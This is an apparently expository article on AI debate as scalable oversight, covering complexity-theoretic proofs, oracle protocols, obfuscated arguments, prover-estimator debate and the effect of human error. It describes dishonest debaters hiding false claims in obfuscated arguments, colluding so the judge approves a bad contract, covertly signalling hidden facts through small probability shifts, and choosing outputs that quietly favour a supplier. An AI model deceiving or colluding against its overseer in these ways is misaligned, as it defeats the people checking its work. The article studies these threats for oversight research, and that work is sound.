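The proof also relies on the PSPACE-completeness of TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. This means that for any problem L in PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm can turn an input x into a formula that is true exactly when x is in L. Irving and colleagues take this result from a standard textbook by Michael Sipser.

In the debate, all three participants first convert x into its formula. A and B then take turns setting its polynomially many variables, and the judge evaluates the formula on those values in polynomial time. If x is in L, the formula is true and A can force a win; otherwise B can.

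Debates of this kind can decide only problems in PSPACE. A machine can work out who should win by examining one line of play at a time and reusing its memory for the next. It has to store only the current line and which moves it has already tried, so polynomial memory is enough. It may have to examine exponentially many lines, but PSPACE puts no limit on time.

Board games are a natural example of the theorem. If Go has a limit on the number of turns, deciding whether the first player can force a win is in PSPACE, and two debaters can settle it by playing the game. The judge only checks that they follow the rules and counts the score at the end, which a beginner can do. But the game's outcome gives the right answer only if the player with the winning position plays perfectly.

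### What perfect play costs

With three variables, A can check all eight possible assignments before its first move, but with k variables there are 2^k. For k = 50 that is about 10^15, which would take 36 years to check at a million a second. For k = 100 it is about 10^30, though the judge still evaluates the formula only once, whatever k is.

A debater can save some work by ignoring branches that cannot affect the result. For example, once A has found one winning value for a variable, it does not need to examine the other value. But every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. Nobody has proved that this is unavoidable, because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different. If they were equal, a polynomial-time debater could always find its winning moves.

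Irving and colleagues illustrate the honest debater's work with the question of how many primes there are below some large number. A states a total and a count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong, and B says which. They repeat this on that half until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

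Suppose A claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. A says that five are below 8 and two are from 8 to 15. B disputes the first count, which should be four. A then says that two of the five are below 4 and three are from 4 to 7, and B disputes the second count. A claims that 4 and 5 are both prime and that there is one prime from 6 to 7. B disputes the claim about 4 and 5, and then specifically that 4 is prime. The judge sees that 4 = 2 × 2, and A loses.

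For 100-bit numbers, this debate takes 100 rounds of simple arithmetic and one primality test, which is easy for the judge. But the debaters have to know the exact counts. Testing every number would take about 10^30 tests. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, which is still about 10^15 steps here.

A dishonest debater may need much less computation. It can state counts at random, which works if its opponent cannot tell which half is wrong. (Obfuscated arguments rely on the same gap, since they take little computation to make and can take too much to refute.) If neither debater can count the primes, the verdict depends on B's guesses, and the theorem guarantees nothing because it only describes perfect play.

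Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the results from complexity theory only analogies, and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argue that, in theory, the system is limited only by the models' capacity and how well people can train them, not by the judge's time. They also worry that winning a debate might require a more capable model than knowing the answer does. If so, AI systems trained through debate would be weaker than others, and developers would be less likely to use them.

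### Halving links the two kinds of debate

The halving protocol is a case of the formula game, as the classical proof about TQBF suggests. A's middle configurations are blocks of "there is" variables, and B's choices are "for every" variables.

Suppose a configuration of M is 100 bits long and M runs for 1,024 steps. Halving the run down to a single step takes ten rounds, so A sets 1,000 variables and B sets ten. A debater who treated the formula as arbitrary and tried every assignment would have to check 2^1,010, or about 10^304, but one who knows that it came from M can find every winning move by running M for 1,024 steps.

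The 2018 theorem treats these two debaters alike because it does not limit the time either may take. Theorem 5.1 also guarantees that running M is enough, which matters whenever M is fast.

The same protocol also covers computations that are far too long to run. A machine whose configurations are S bits long has at most 2^S configurations. If it repeated one, it would loop forever, so a computation that halts takes at most 2^S steps. Log T is therefore at most S, so the debate lasts at most S rounds and V's time, O(S log T), is O(S²). If S is polynomial in n, so is V's time, even when T is exponential.

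With S = 100, V reads about 10,000 bits, while M may take up to 2^100 steps, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run that many. An honest debater needs the result of the run before it can state the first middle configuration.

Irving and colleagues described this use of halving in 2018, for simulating a physical process over an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch a proof of the 2018 result in the same way, without mentioning formulas, in the 2026 paper that contains the PSPACE/poly theorem.

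Theorem 5.1 holds for these long computations too. The honest debater takes O(T log T) time, which is only a factor of log T more than M takes, and this factor is at most S. When T is exponential, the honest debater needs exponential time because running M already takes that long. Doubly efficient debate uses the same recursion as the halving proof of the 2018 theorem, but it admits only problems for which T is polynomial in n.

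The transcript protocol can be extended in a similar way. A would have to write an exponentially long transcript, but V would still finish quickly because B can name any one of 2^100 steps with 100 bits. Barnes and Christiano showed in 2020 that debaters with unlimited time who can also use cross-examination can decide NEXP, the problems whose solutions take up to exponential time to check.

In the table, "polynomial" and "exponential" refer to the length of the input, n. In every row, the guarantee holds against a dishonest debater with unlimited time.

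| Problem class and protocol | Honest debater's time | Dishonest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P^O: M supplied, transcript protocol (Theorem 5.3) | O(T log T), with T polynomial | No limit | O(l log T) | At most 1 |
| NP^O: witness supplied, transcript protocol (Theorem 7.1) | O(T log T), with T polynomial, not counting the search for w | No limit | O(l log T) | At most 1 |
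| PSPACE: formula game (2018) | No limit; exponential with every known method | No limit | Polynomial | No oracle in the model |
| Polynomial memory and exponential T: halving protocol (Theorem 5.1) | O(T log T), which is exponential | No limit | O(S log T), which is polynomial | At most 1 |

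## Why an oracle calls for a second debater

In both protocols, B's job is to lead V to the step worth checking. A judge who faces a single prover has to find that step some other way. Complexity theorists know remarkably good ways of doing this for ordinary computations, and two of their best-known theorems need only one prover:

- IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper, states that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The judge tosses coins and accepts a small risk of error.
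- The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof") states that anyone with a solution to a problem in NP can write it in a form that a judge can check by reading three bits picked at random. The judge has a fixed chance of catching a false solution, however long it is.

Both theorems are about computations without an oracle, so they don't show that debate is unnecessary for computations with one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorems are false when the computation can consult an oracle, and cite 1994 papers by Chang and colleagues and by Fortnow.

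### Theorems that survive an oracle

A theorem relativizes if, for any oracle, it remains true when every party has access to that oracle. Theorems 5.1 and 5.3 relativize because their proofs use O only by querying it. Chen and colleagues note that the 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE also relativizes.

IP = PSPACE does not hold relative to every oracle. For some oracles, a machine with polynomial memory and access to the oracle can solve problems whose answers no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time judge.

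This matters for supervising AI because nobody can write a person's judgement as code. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

Adding a second prover does not by itself make a theorem relativize. Feige and Kilian (1997) studied two competing provers with unlimited computing power and found protocols for PSPACE that use fewer rounds than a single prover needs. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that Feige and Kilian's methods are algebraic and do not relativize. A debate protocol that relativizes therefore needs a second debater and must also avoid those algebraic methods.

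### A million answers, one of them no

Suppose a contract has a million clauses, and M approves it exactly when the oracle accepts every clause. M's output is then the AND of a million oracle answers. One clause is unacceptable, but a single prover, A, reports that all of them are acceptable.

If V picks 1,000 of the 1,000,000 clauses at random and asks the oracle about each, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one. V would need 500,000 questions for a 50% chance. A second debater who knows the answers can name the bad clause in 20 bits, and V then catches the lie with one question.

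A cleverer protocol between V and A would not help. Take any protocol where an honest prover always convinces V to approve a contract with no bad clauses. Let p_i be the probability that V asks about clause i when the protocol is run on such a contract.

If clause i becomes unacceptable and nothing else changes, a dishonest prover can still follow the honest strategy as if clause i were acceptable. Unless V asks about clause i, it receives the same messages and answers as before, so it approves the bad contract with probability at least 1 − p_i. For this probability to be at most 1/3 whichever clause is bad, each p_i must be at least 2/3. The average number of clauses V asks about is the sum of the million p_i, which is therefore more than 666,666.

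V could do equally well without a prover by checking 666,667 clauses picked at random, which include the bad one with probability 2/3. So for this problem, no protocol with a single prover improves on checking clauses at random.

The argument also rules out some other ways of doing without B:

- Limiting A's computing power does not help, because the dishonest prover only has to run the honest strategy with one answer changed. Cryptography protects V from provers who cannot do enough computation, but this lie takes no extra computation.
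- More provers do not help if they all want the contract approved. V could question a hundred of them in separate rooms, and each could act as if clause i were acceptable.
- A written proof that V reads selectively does not help either, because the dishonest prover can write the proof that would have been correct if clause i were acceptable.

The argument fails once an honest B takes part. B queries the oracle on every clause, so B's messages change when the answer on clause i changes, and A cannot stop V from seeing those messages.

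A single prover is enough for the opposite claim. If A claims that the contract is unacceptable, it can name the bad clause, and V can check that clause with one question. But V does not know in advance which claim is true, and a prover who wants the contract approved will not name the bad clause. For some computations, neither result is easy to prove. For example, if M outputs 1 when the number of unacceptable clauses is even, every answer affects the output, so a single prover cannot prove either result with few questions, but the transcript protocol still needs at most one.

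In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general impossibility result. ROM stands for "random oracle model", and an "argument" is a proof system that protects the judge only against provers with limited resources. Chen and colleagues report the result as showing that no interactive proof relativizes for all computations. The intuition is close to the contract example. If an oracle's answers are random, and a computation makes many queries and gives the right output only if every answer is correct, V would have to check every answer and so would not be efficient.

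A larger version of the contract example shows why IP = PSPACE can fail when there is an oracle. Suppose the question is whether the oracle says yes to every string of n bits. A machine can ask about the strings one at a time, so polynomial memory is enough. But for n = 100 there are about 10^30 strings, and a polynomial-time V cannot ask about even two-thirds of them. A full proof also has to construct one oracle on which every V fails. With two debaters, if some string gets a no, B can name it and V can ask about it, although B may need exponential time to find it.

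### Why algebra needs more than a black box

Shamir's proof and the original proofs of the PCP theorem avoid spot checks by turning logic into algebra. NOT z becomes 1 − z, and y AND z becomes y × z. These expressions give the right results for 0 and 1, and they can also be evaluated at other numbers. A lie about one input of 0s and 1s then causes errors at nearly all the other numbers.

Suppose a contract has only two clauses, numbered 0 and 1, and only clause 0 is acceptable. The correct answers, 1 for clause 0 and 0 for clause 1, lie on the line 1 − z. A prover who claims that both clauses are acceptable is in effect claiming that the line is constant at 1. If V compares the two lines at z = 0 or z = 1, picked at random, they differ half the time.

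Now let z be any whole number from 0 to 100, and do the arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The two lines agree only at z = 0, so a random z exposes the lie with probability 100/101.

To make this comparison, V needs the correct value at a point such as z = 57. If the answers come from a known formula, V can compute 1 − 57, which is 45 modulo 101. But if they come from a person reading a contract with two clauses, V can't ask for the value, because there is no clause 57. V could calculate it from the real answers, but would need all of them, which V is trying to avoid.

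The same difficulty arises in cryptography, in short proofs about computations that use hash functions or digital signatures. Designers often replace these functions with versions that suit the algebra of known proof systems. In *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, Chiesa and Liu (2020) prove several impossibility results for proofs about computations with oracles, and take them as strong evidence that this tailoring is unavoidable. Such a replacement is not possible when the oracle is a person's judgement, which has no algebraic version.

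### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

The contract with one bad clause is an extreme case, because changing a single answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues show that one prover can be enough when the result is less sensitive to wrong answers. They call a computation ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

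Suppose M reviews 10,000 studies of caffeine and learning. It queries the oracle on whether each study has clear flaws, averages the results of those that don't, and reports whether caffeine helps. If misjudging any 100 studies would not change the conclusion, M is 1%-robust.

If M's later questions depend on earlier answers, one wrong answer can change the rest of the computation. Chen and colleagues count only the original mistake towards ε, not the later questions that change as a result. So a computation with an important early question may not be robust, even if that question is one of thousands.

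The simplest of their protocols for robust computations has three stages:

1. A runs M and lists every oracle question with its answer. It sends V a short string computed from the list with a hash function, which commits A to the list.
2. A proves that it has a list matching this string, that M would ask exactly these questions if the answers were right, and that M would then output 1. The proof uses a cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992. It needs no oracle, because it treats the answers as given.
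3. V picks 2/ε entries at random. A reveals them, and V puts those questions to the oracle.

For the review of studies, V asks 200 questions instead of 10,000. If more than 1% of A's answers are wrong, all 200 random checks miss them with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, M's output is still correct. Chen and colleagues guarantee a total error of at most 1/2. Ten runs bring this below one in 1,000 and use 2,000 questions in total.

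This guarantee holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, for the same reason that hashing would weaken the halving protocol.

Two other protocols avoid cryptography and remain sound against provers with unlimited time. They use interactive proofs of proximity, in which a judge reads a few entries of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every valid one. These proofs normally assume that the string is already fixed, but here V has to get the entries from A, who may lie.

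If no oracle query depends on an earlier answer, V can check the answers with the oracle, and A can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that the queries are the ones M would make. If queries do depend on earlier answers, A must first send checksums of its answers so that it cannot change them later.

### Why the contract is not robust

If every clause of the million-clause contract is acceptable, changing one answer turns M's output from 1 to 0, so M is not ε-robust for any ε of 1/1,000,000 or larger. For a smaller ε, the definition allows no wrong answers, so every computation is robust. Chen and colleagues exclude that case for their protocols without cryptography. Such a small ε would not reduce the number of questions, since 1/ε would be more than a million.

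The paper argues that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on every answer being right would not mean much. It suggests that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking redundant questions does not fix the contract. Suppose M asks about each clause 101 times, in different words, and takes the majority. M now asks 101 million questions, but 51 wrong answers about one clause can still change the output. M can therefore tolerate at most 50 wrong answers, so 1/ε is about two million, which is worse than before. Repeating questions protects against randomly scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers on the same clause.

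Restricting the question to contracts with either no bad clauses or at least 2% bad ones can help. M can then approve any contract with fewer than 1% bad clauses. The result stays correct even if the answers are wrong on slightly less than 1% of the clauses, and a few hundred questions are enough. But this restriction excludes contracts whose only flaw is a single misplaced comma or well-placed phrase, and such flaws are what make contracts and laws hard to check.

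### Oracles that follow a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also drop the robustness requirement and instead assume that the oracle has algebraic structure. A low-degree oracle computes its answers from a polynomial of limited degree, and anyone can also query it at points that do not correspond to real questions.

With such an oracle, V can check the contract without a prover. We number the clauses with 20 bits and count any unused numbers as acceptable. The answers extend to a polynomial in 20 variables. With one bad clause, this polynomial is 1 minus a product of 20 factors, each either a variable or 1 minus a variable. If each variable can take about a billion values, the product is zero at a random point with probability at most 20 in a billion. V can therefore ask the oracle for the value at one random point and reject the contract unless the answer is 1.

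The earlier argument against single provers changes one oracle answer and keeps the rest fixed. It does not apply to a low-degree oracle, because changing one answer changes the oracle's values almost everywhere.

Chen and colleagues' protocol extends the idea to any polynomial-size computation with such an oracle. A encodes all of M's oracle queries in one polynomial, G, and the answers in another, F, and commits to both. A then proves that M outputs 1 if it makes these queries and receives these answers. Finally, V picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from A, and queries the oracle on G(u) to check that the answer is F(u).

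If F is wrong anywhere, it agrees with the oracle's true answers at only a small fraction of the possible points. For a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, it agrees at no more than 100 million of the 2^128 points, so the chance that a random point fails to expose the error is at most about 3 in 10^31. The guarantee holds only against polynomial-time provers, because it depends on cryptographic commitments.

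Chen and colleagues mention a database such as the web as a possible use, since any table of bits extends to a low-degree polynomial. But V has to trust whoever supplies the polynomial's values, and the value at a typical point depends on every entry in the table. The difficulty is greater for human judgement, because G(u) is usually not a question anyone could read.

### Where a second debater is still needed

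The table compares these protocols with the transcript protocol. For the protocols without cryptography, the probability of error is at most 2^(−σ), and d is the number of levels of questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Judge's oracle questions | Dishonest prover's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prover, robust computation, questions independent of earlier answers | O(σ/ε) | No limit |
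| One prover, robust computation, d levels of questions | About σd/ε, up to logarithmic factors | No limit |
| One prover, robust computation, with cryptography | O(1/ε) | Polynomial |
| One prover, low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | Polynomial |
| Two debaters, any computation with a fixed oracle (Theorem 5.3) | At most 1 | No limit |

A second debater is still needed when a few answers among many can decide the result and the oracle answers only real questions. Examples are approving a contract that one bad clause could make unacceptable, and any count where a single item matters. For the million-clause contract, the counting argument shows that no single-prover protocol can remove this need without assuming something more about the contract or the oracle.

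One prover is enough for robust computations, but this requires more human judgements than using two debaters and leaves some chance of error. With two debaters, one judgement is enough, and the result is certain to be correct if the debater on the correct side plays the honest strategy. Every single-prover protocol in the table also includes time for V to read the whole input, which the transcript protocol avoids.

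Low-degree oracles are an intermediate case. Chen and colleagues give no general protocol for them that is sound against a prover with unlimited time unless the computation is also robust.

It is unknown how often one prover would be enough in practice. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust, whether their protocols can run efficiently, and whether weaker assumptions about the oracle would be enough, for example that a simple machine learning model could learn its answers.

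## What the theorems assume, and what fails without each assumption

The transcript protocol can settle contracts that no single prover can, but its guarantee depends on several assumptions. The task must have a procedure M whose steps a person could judge. The debaters must have enough time to carry out M, and they must know how the person would answer V's question. That answer is assumed never to vary and is treated as the truth. The debater on the correct side must also play the honest strategy. Theorems 5.1 and 7.1 share these assumptions.

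### Steps that people can judge

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the strongest version of the objection that an AI system might reach its answers in a way no person could follow. Under this hypothesis, a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so a version of the system's reasoning that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

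A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. Suppose a model has learned a shortcut that takes a million steps, and the version that people can judge takes the square of that number. Theorem 5.3 then applies with T equal to a trillion, so A has to write a trillion entries. The post considers a case where T is about as large as the model's entire training set.

It describes such cases with two oracles. O still represents human judgement, and a second oracle, D, represents what the debaters can judge immediately from what they have learned. Each oracle can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Whenever O answers 0 or 1, D gives the same answer, but D also answers 0 or 1 to some questions where O answers "I don't know". A program that consults only O can compute any of D's answers, though it may need many steps.

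Suppose M reviews a contract by asking D 1,000 questions, such as whether a clause would survive in court. A lawyer cannot answer these at a glance, but she can judge any single step of a 1,000-step argument for each answer. The full review then has a million steps. A recursive debate seems to avoid most of them:

1. A writes down the 1,000 answers.
2. B names one that is wrong.
3. A writes out the 1,000-step argument for that answer.
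4. B names a wrong step in the argument.
5. V checks that step with at most one question to O.

A writes about 2,000 steps instead of a million, or 2T instead of T². More levels would save more. With three levels of 1,000 steps, A would write 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

### False claims that nobody can find

This works if D gives the correct answer to every question, because B can consult D to find the wrong one. But A can write 0 or 1 where D's answer is "I don't know". Suppose A does this for all 1,000 questions and exactly one of its answers is wrong. Neither debater knows which one, and to find it B may have to work through all 1,000 arguments, which again takes a million steps. If B guesses instead, it has one chance in 1,000 of picking the answer that is wrong. If it picks any other, A defends a true answer and wins.

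Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano described it in 2020 with an example close to the earlier prime-number protocol. A claims that x, the product of two large secret primes, is prime. It divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. As before, both debaters can tell that A is lying, but neither can find a factor, so neither can say which one or two of the 1,000 claims are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in the prover-estimator paper that obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

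V cannot solve the problem by letting B win whenever B says that some claim must be false, because B′ could say the same about a true argument.

Theorem 5.3 avoids obfuscation by making A write out everything, down to steps that O can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of the code works, so that the documentation answers any plausible criticism. The protocol stays correct, but some tasks become impossible, such as those that would require a debater to write out a division for every possible factor of x.

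*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another remedy, in which B tests whether A could know its answers. B multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of A about the factors of the product. B knows the factors, so it can expose a false claim. The test requires B to create questions that it can answer and that A cannot tell apart from real ones. B cannot construct such solved examples for some problems, such as finding an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a prescribed output. A reader of the post also objected that A could reply "I don't know" to the test question. The researchers answered that they did not know how to make this protocol work, and that they had a better one.

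### Recursive debate for arguments that tolerate errors

The better protocol was prover-estimator debate, in which B estimates the probability that each of A's q subclaims is true and no longer has to find the false one. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the last level a person supplies the answer. If A named the right direction, it earns a reward proportional to B's error.

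Suppose one of the q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. B assigns each a 1/q probability of being false. A will probably pick a true subclaim, for which B's estimate is off by only 1/q. If A obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to 1/q², so A gains almost nothing.

However, B can also defeat some correct arguments in the same way, by assigning a small doubt to each of many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest A only if its argument is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is unstable, but an honest B can still defeat incorrect arguments.

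The guarantee concerns payoffs. In a debate with d levels, an honest A that has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For every strategy of A, some strategy of B limits A's average payoff to

p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where p is the fraction of questions that A answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as the designer likes. B's computation grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², and each step of it may consult A. The factor q·2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims but about 10 billion for ten, so the theorem is practical only when q is small. A revision of July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

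Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems without asking B for estimates. In their protocol, A splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, B shows this and A loses at once. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it. After d levels, a person judges the final subclaim.

In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and A counts 66 in favour. If the claim is in fact false, at most 49 papers support it, so A has lied about at least 17 of the 66. B picks one of the 66 at random and finds a lie more than a quarter of the time. If A counts only 50 papers in favour, a single lie could have decided the result, and B might find it only one time in 50.

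Fractional block sensitivity makes this a general measure. B gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would change A's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest sum of weights over all subclaims that meets this condition. With 66 papers in favour, B can give each a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9.

B then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If A's conclusion is false, correcting all of A's false answers would change it. Those answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, and B picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, B catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

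In the earlier tree, with five levels of splitting into 99 claims, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 1,024 if ρ is 4 throughout. An honest A never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim. About 4,700 debates will therefore catch a false claim 99% of the time, using up to 4,700 human judgements. The transcript protocol needs only one judgement, but its debaters have to work through the whole tree.

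No protocol can do much better if the oracle only answers questions, because Li and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to ρ^d on the combined queries of B and the judge. Recursion is therefore useless for a contract that one bad clause can spoil. Reversing any single answer would change the verdict, so every clause needs a weight of 1, and ρ equals the number of clauses.

Splitting the work into halves does not help either. A whole run is correct only if both halves are correct, so ρ = 2. With log T levels, this gives 2^(log T) = T, so A still has to write out the full transcript for such contracts.

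### Predicting what people would answer

The theorems assume that the debaters always predict human answers correctly. Suppose instead that B makes one mistake about the eight-clause contract, in which clause 6 is unacceptable. A′ claims that all the clauses are fine and writes 1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1.

| B's predictions | Step B names | The person's answer | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 6 | Clause 6 is unacceptable | Reject, correctly |
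| Wrong about clause 6 | Any step, such as 8 | Clause 8 is acceptable | Approve, wrongly |
| Wrong about clause 3 | 3 | Clause 3 is acceptable | Approve, wrongly |

In the second row, B runs M honestly, and its transcript matches A's in every entry. B has no error to name, so it can only guess. The person would have recognised clause 6 as unacceptable, but nobody asks her about it. In the third row, B wrongly names clause 3 as an error and cannot then name clause 6.

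Similarly, an honest A that predicts each answer correctly 99.99% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all 10,000 answers right only 37% of the time. When M's output depends on whether the number of unacceptable clauses is even, A's transcript contains an error the other 63% of the time, and an opponent who predicts perfectly can identify it.

Two debaters built from the same model may also misread the same clause. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do alignment research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

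Training partly addresses this objection. A person answers every question that V asks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the models to learn more about human judgement as they train. But the person is asked only about steps that B names. If both models misread a clause, B names it only by chance, so training corrects such mistakes slowly. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may overstate what AI systems can do, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

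For arguments with low sensitivity, Li and colleagues' protocol removes the requirement that B know which of A's answers are wrong. B instead chooses subclaims from the structure of the argument. A must still know the answers.

### When the person is wrong

Suppose the debaters correctly predict that people would reject clause 6, but the person who answers V's question reads it carelessly and accepts it. V then approves the bad contract even though B named the right step. The opposite mistake can make V reject a good contract, since B′ can name any clause and the person may wrongly reject that clause.

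Occasional errors matter less in a debate than in direct checking. Suppose a reader wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable clauses, at random. If she reads all 1,000 clauses of a good contract, she will almost certainly reject at least one. In a debate she answers only one question, so the contract passes 99% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three people reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%, if their errors are independent.

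Errors that everyone makes are harder to correct, because a majority vote repeats them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. Training may also push models towards such errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

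If people always misjudge the same clauses, the oracle is still a fixed function, and the theorems still hold. They then guarantee that V reaches the verdict M would reach with those mistaken answers. Debate reproduces the result of unlimited human checking, including its mistakes, with much less human checking. If every lawyer would wrongly accept clause 6, V approves the contract, and so would a team of lawyers who read all of it.

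A better M can sometimes tolerate wrong judgements. In the earlier review of 10,000 studies, misjudging any 100 of them would not change the conclusion. If people consistently misjudge 60, M still reaches the right conclusion, and by Theorem 5.3 so does V. A must write down the answers people would actually give, including the 60 wrong ones, because if A writes the correct judgement for any of those 60 studies, B can name it and win.

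*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from May 2025, also requires M to handle human error. M has to ask enough questions to overcome random noise and remain safe when people are systematically wrong. No such design can work for a contract where every clause matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open which computations debate could verify if the oracle were wrong on a limited or random set of questions.

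### Why the theorem for random answers does not cover the fixed case

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 6.2, the oracle can answer the same question differently at different times. At each step, A states the probability that the next entry is 1, and the debaters jointly toss a coin with that probability to choose the entry. B can stop the debate at any step. V then asks the oracle that step's question many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's stated probability.

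The number of repetitions depends on K, which measures how sensitive M is to the oracle's probabilities. If none of these probabilities changes by more than δ, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by less than Kδ. V has to detect errors of about 1/(600K) in A's stated probability, which takes a number of samples proportional to K².

Theorem 6.2 also covers a fixed oracle, but K was already 8 for the eight-clause contract, and it grows with the number of clauses. Suppose M approves a contract if all m clauses are acceptable, and the oracle accepts every one of them with certainty. Now lower each probability from 1 to 1 − δ. The probability of approval falls from 1 to

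(1 − δ)^m ≈ 1 − mδ

for small δ, so K has to be about m. If M takes one step per clause, then K is about T, and V's questions grow with T². For 10,000 clauses, K² is 100 million even before the large constants. V could read the whole contract with 10,000 questions, and the transcript protocol needs only one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Theorem 6.2 saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T. Their example of high sensitivity is the XOR of many people's answers, which is 1 if an odd number say yes. They consider this statistic almost meaningless when individual answers are uncertain. But their own motivating example, a contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions, is just as sensitive. By contrast, for majority votes with at least two-thirds in favour, K is at most about 4, because stability limits it in the same way as ρ.

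The deterministic case is easier because each entry is either 0 or 1, so a false entry cannot be only slightly wrong. One oracle answer is enough to expose the first false entry, however sensitive M is. With random answers, A′ can shift each of its T probabilities by too little for V to notice, and together these shifts can change the verdict.

### One side has to play honestly

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models. This objection does not apply to the theorems in this form, because the honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater still needs enough time for its own work. If B has time to check only the first 5,000 of 10,000 clauses, it cannot find a bad one among the rest. Relative ability matters more in prover-estimator debate, where B's strategy consults A's many times and so needs more computation than A's.

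Chen and colleagues' other concern, that one side has to be truthful, does apply. If A′ lies about clause 6 and B also wants the contract approved, B can name an acceptable clause, and V then approves the contract.

The best reply is that B loses the debate by doing so, and a debater that cares only about winning would avoid that. Whether training produces such debaters is a separate question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

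A debater might also win honestly while pursuing another aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a judge can learn different things from debates that end in the same correct verdict. For example, a debater can correctly prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked about the cause.

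In the protocol of Theorem 6.2, A can shift its stated probabilities slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. The shifts are too small for B to challenge and hardly change A's chance of winning, but over many rounds they can reveal a good deal. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B object when A's reports drift in one direction over a series of rounds, which gives V more to check.

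Their analysis sets aside steps whose outcome is nearly certain, because these leave little room for such signals. When the oracle is fixed and M uses no randomness, every step is like this. Each input has only one true transcript, so an honest A has no choice about what to write in the transcript protocol.

In Theorem 7.1, however, A chooses the witness. If several draft contracts meet a client's brief, A can offer the one that favours a particular supplier, and B will find no error in it. The client can prevent this only by making M test for such favouritism.
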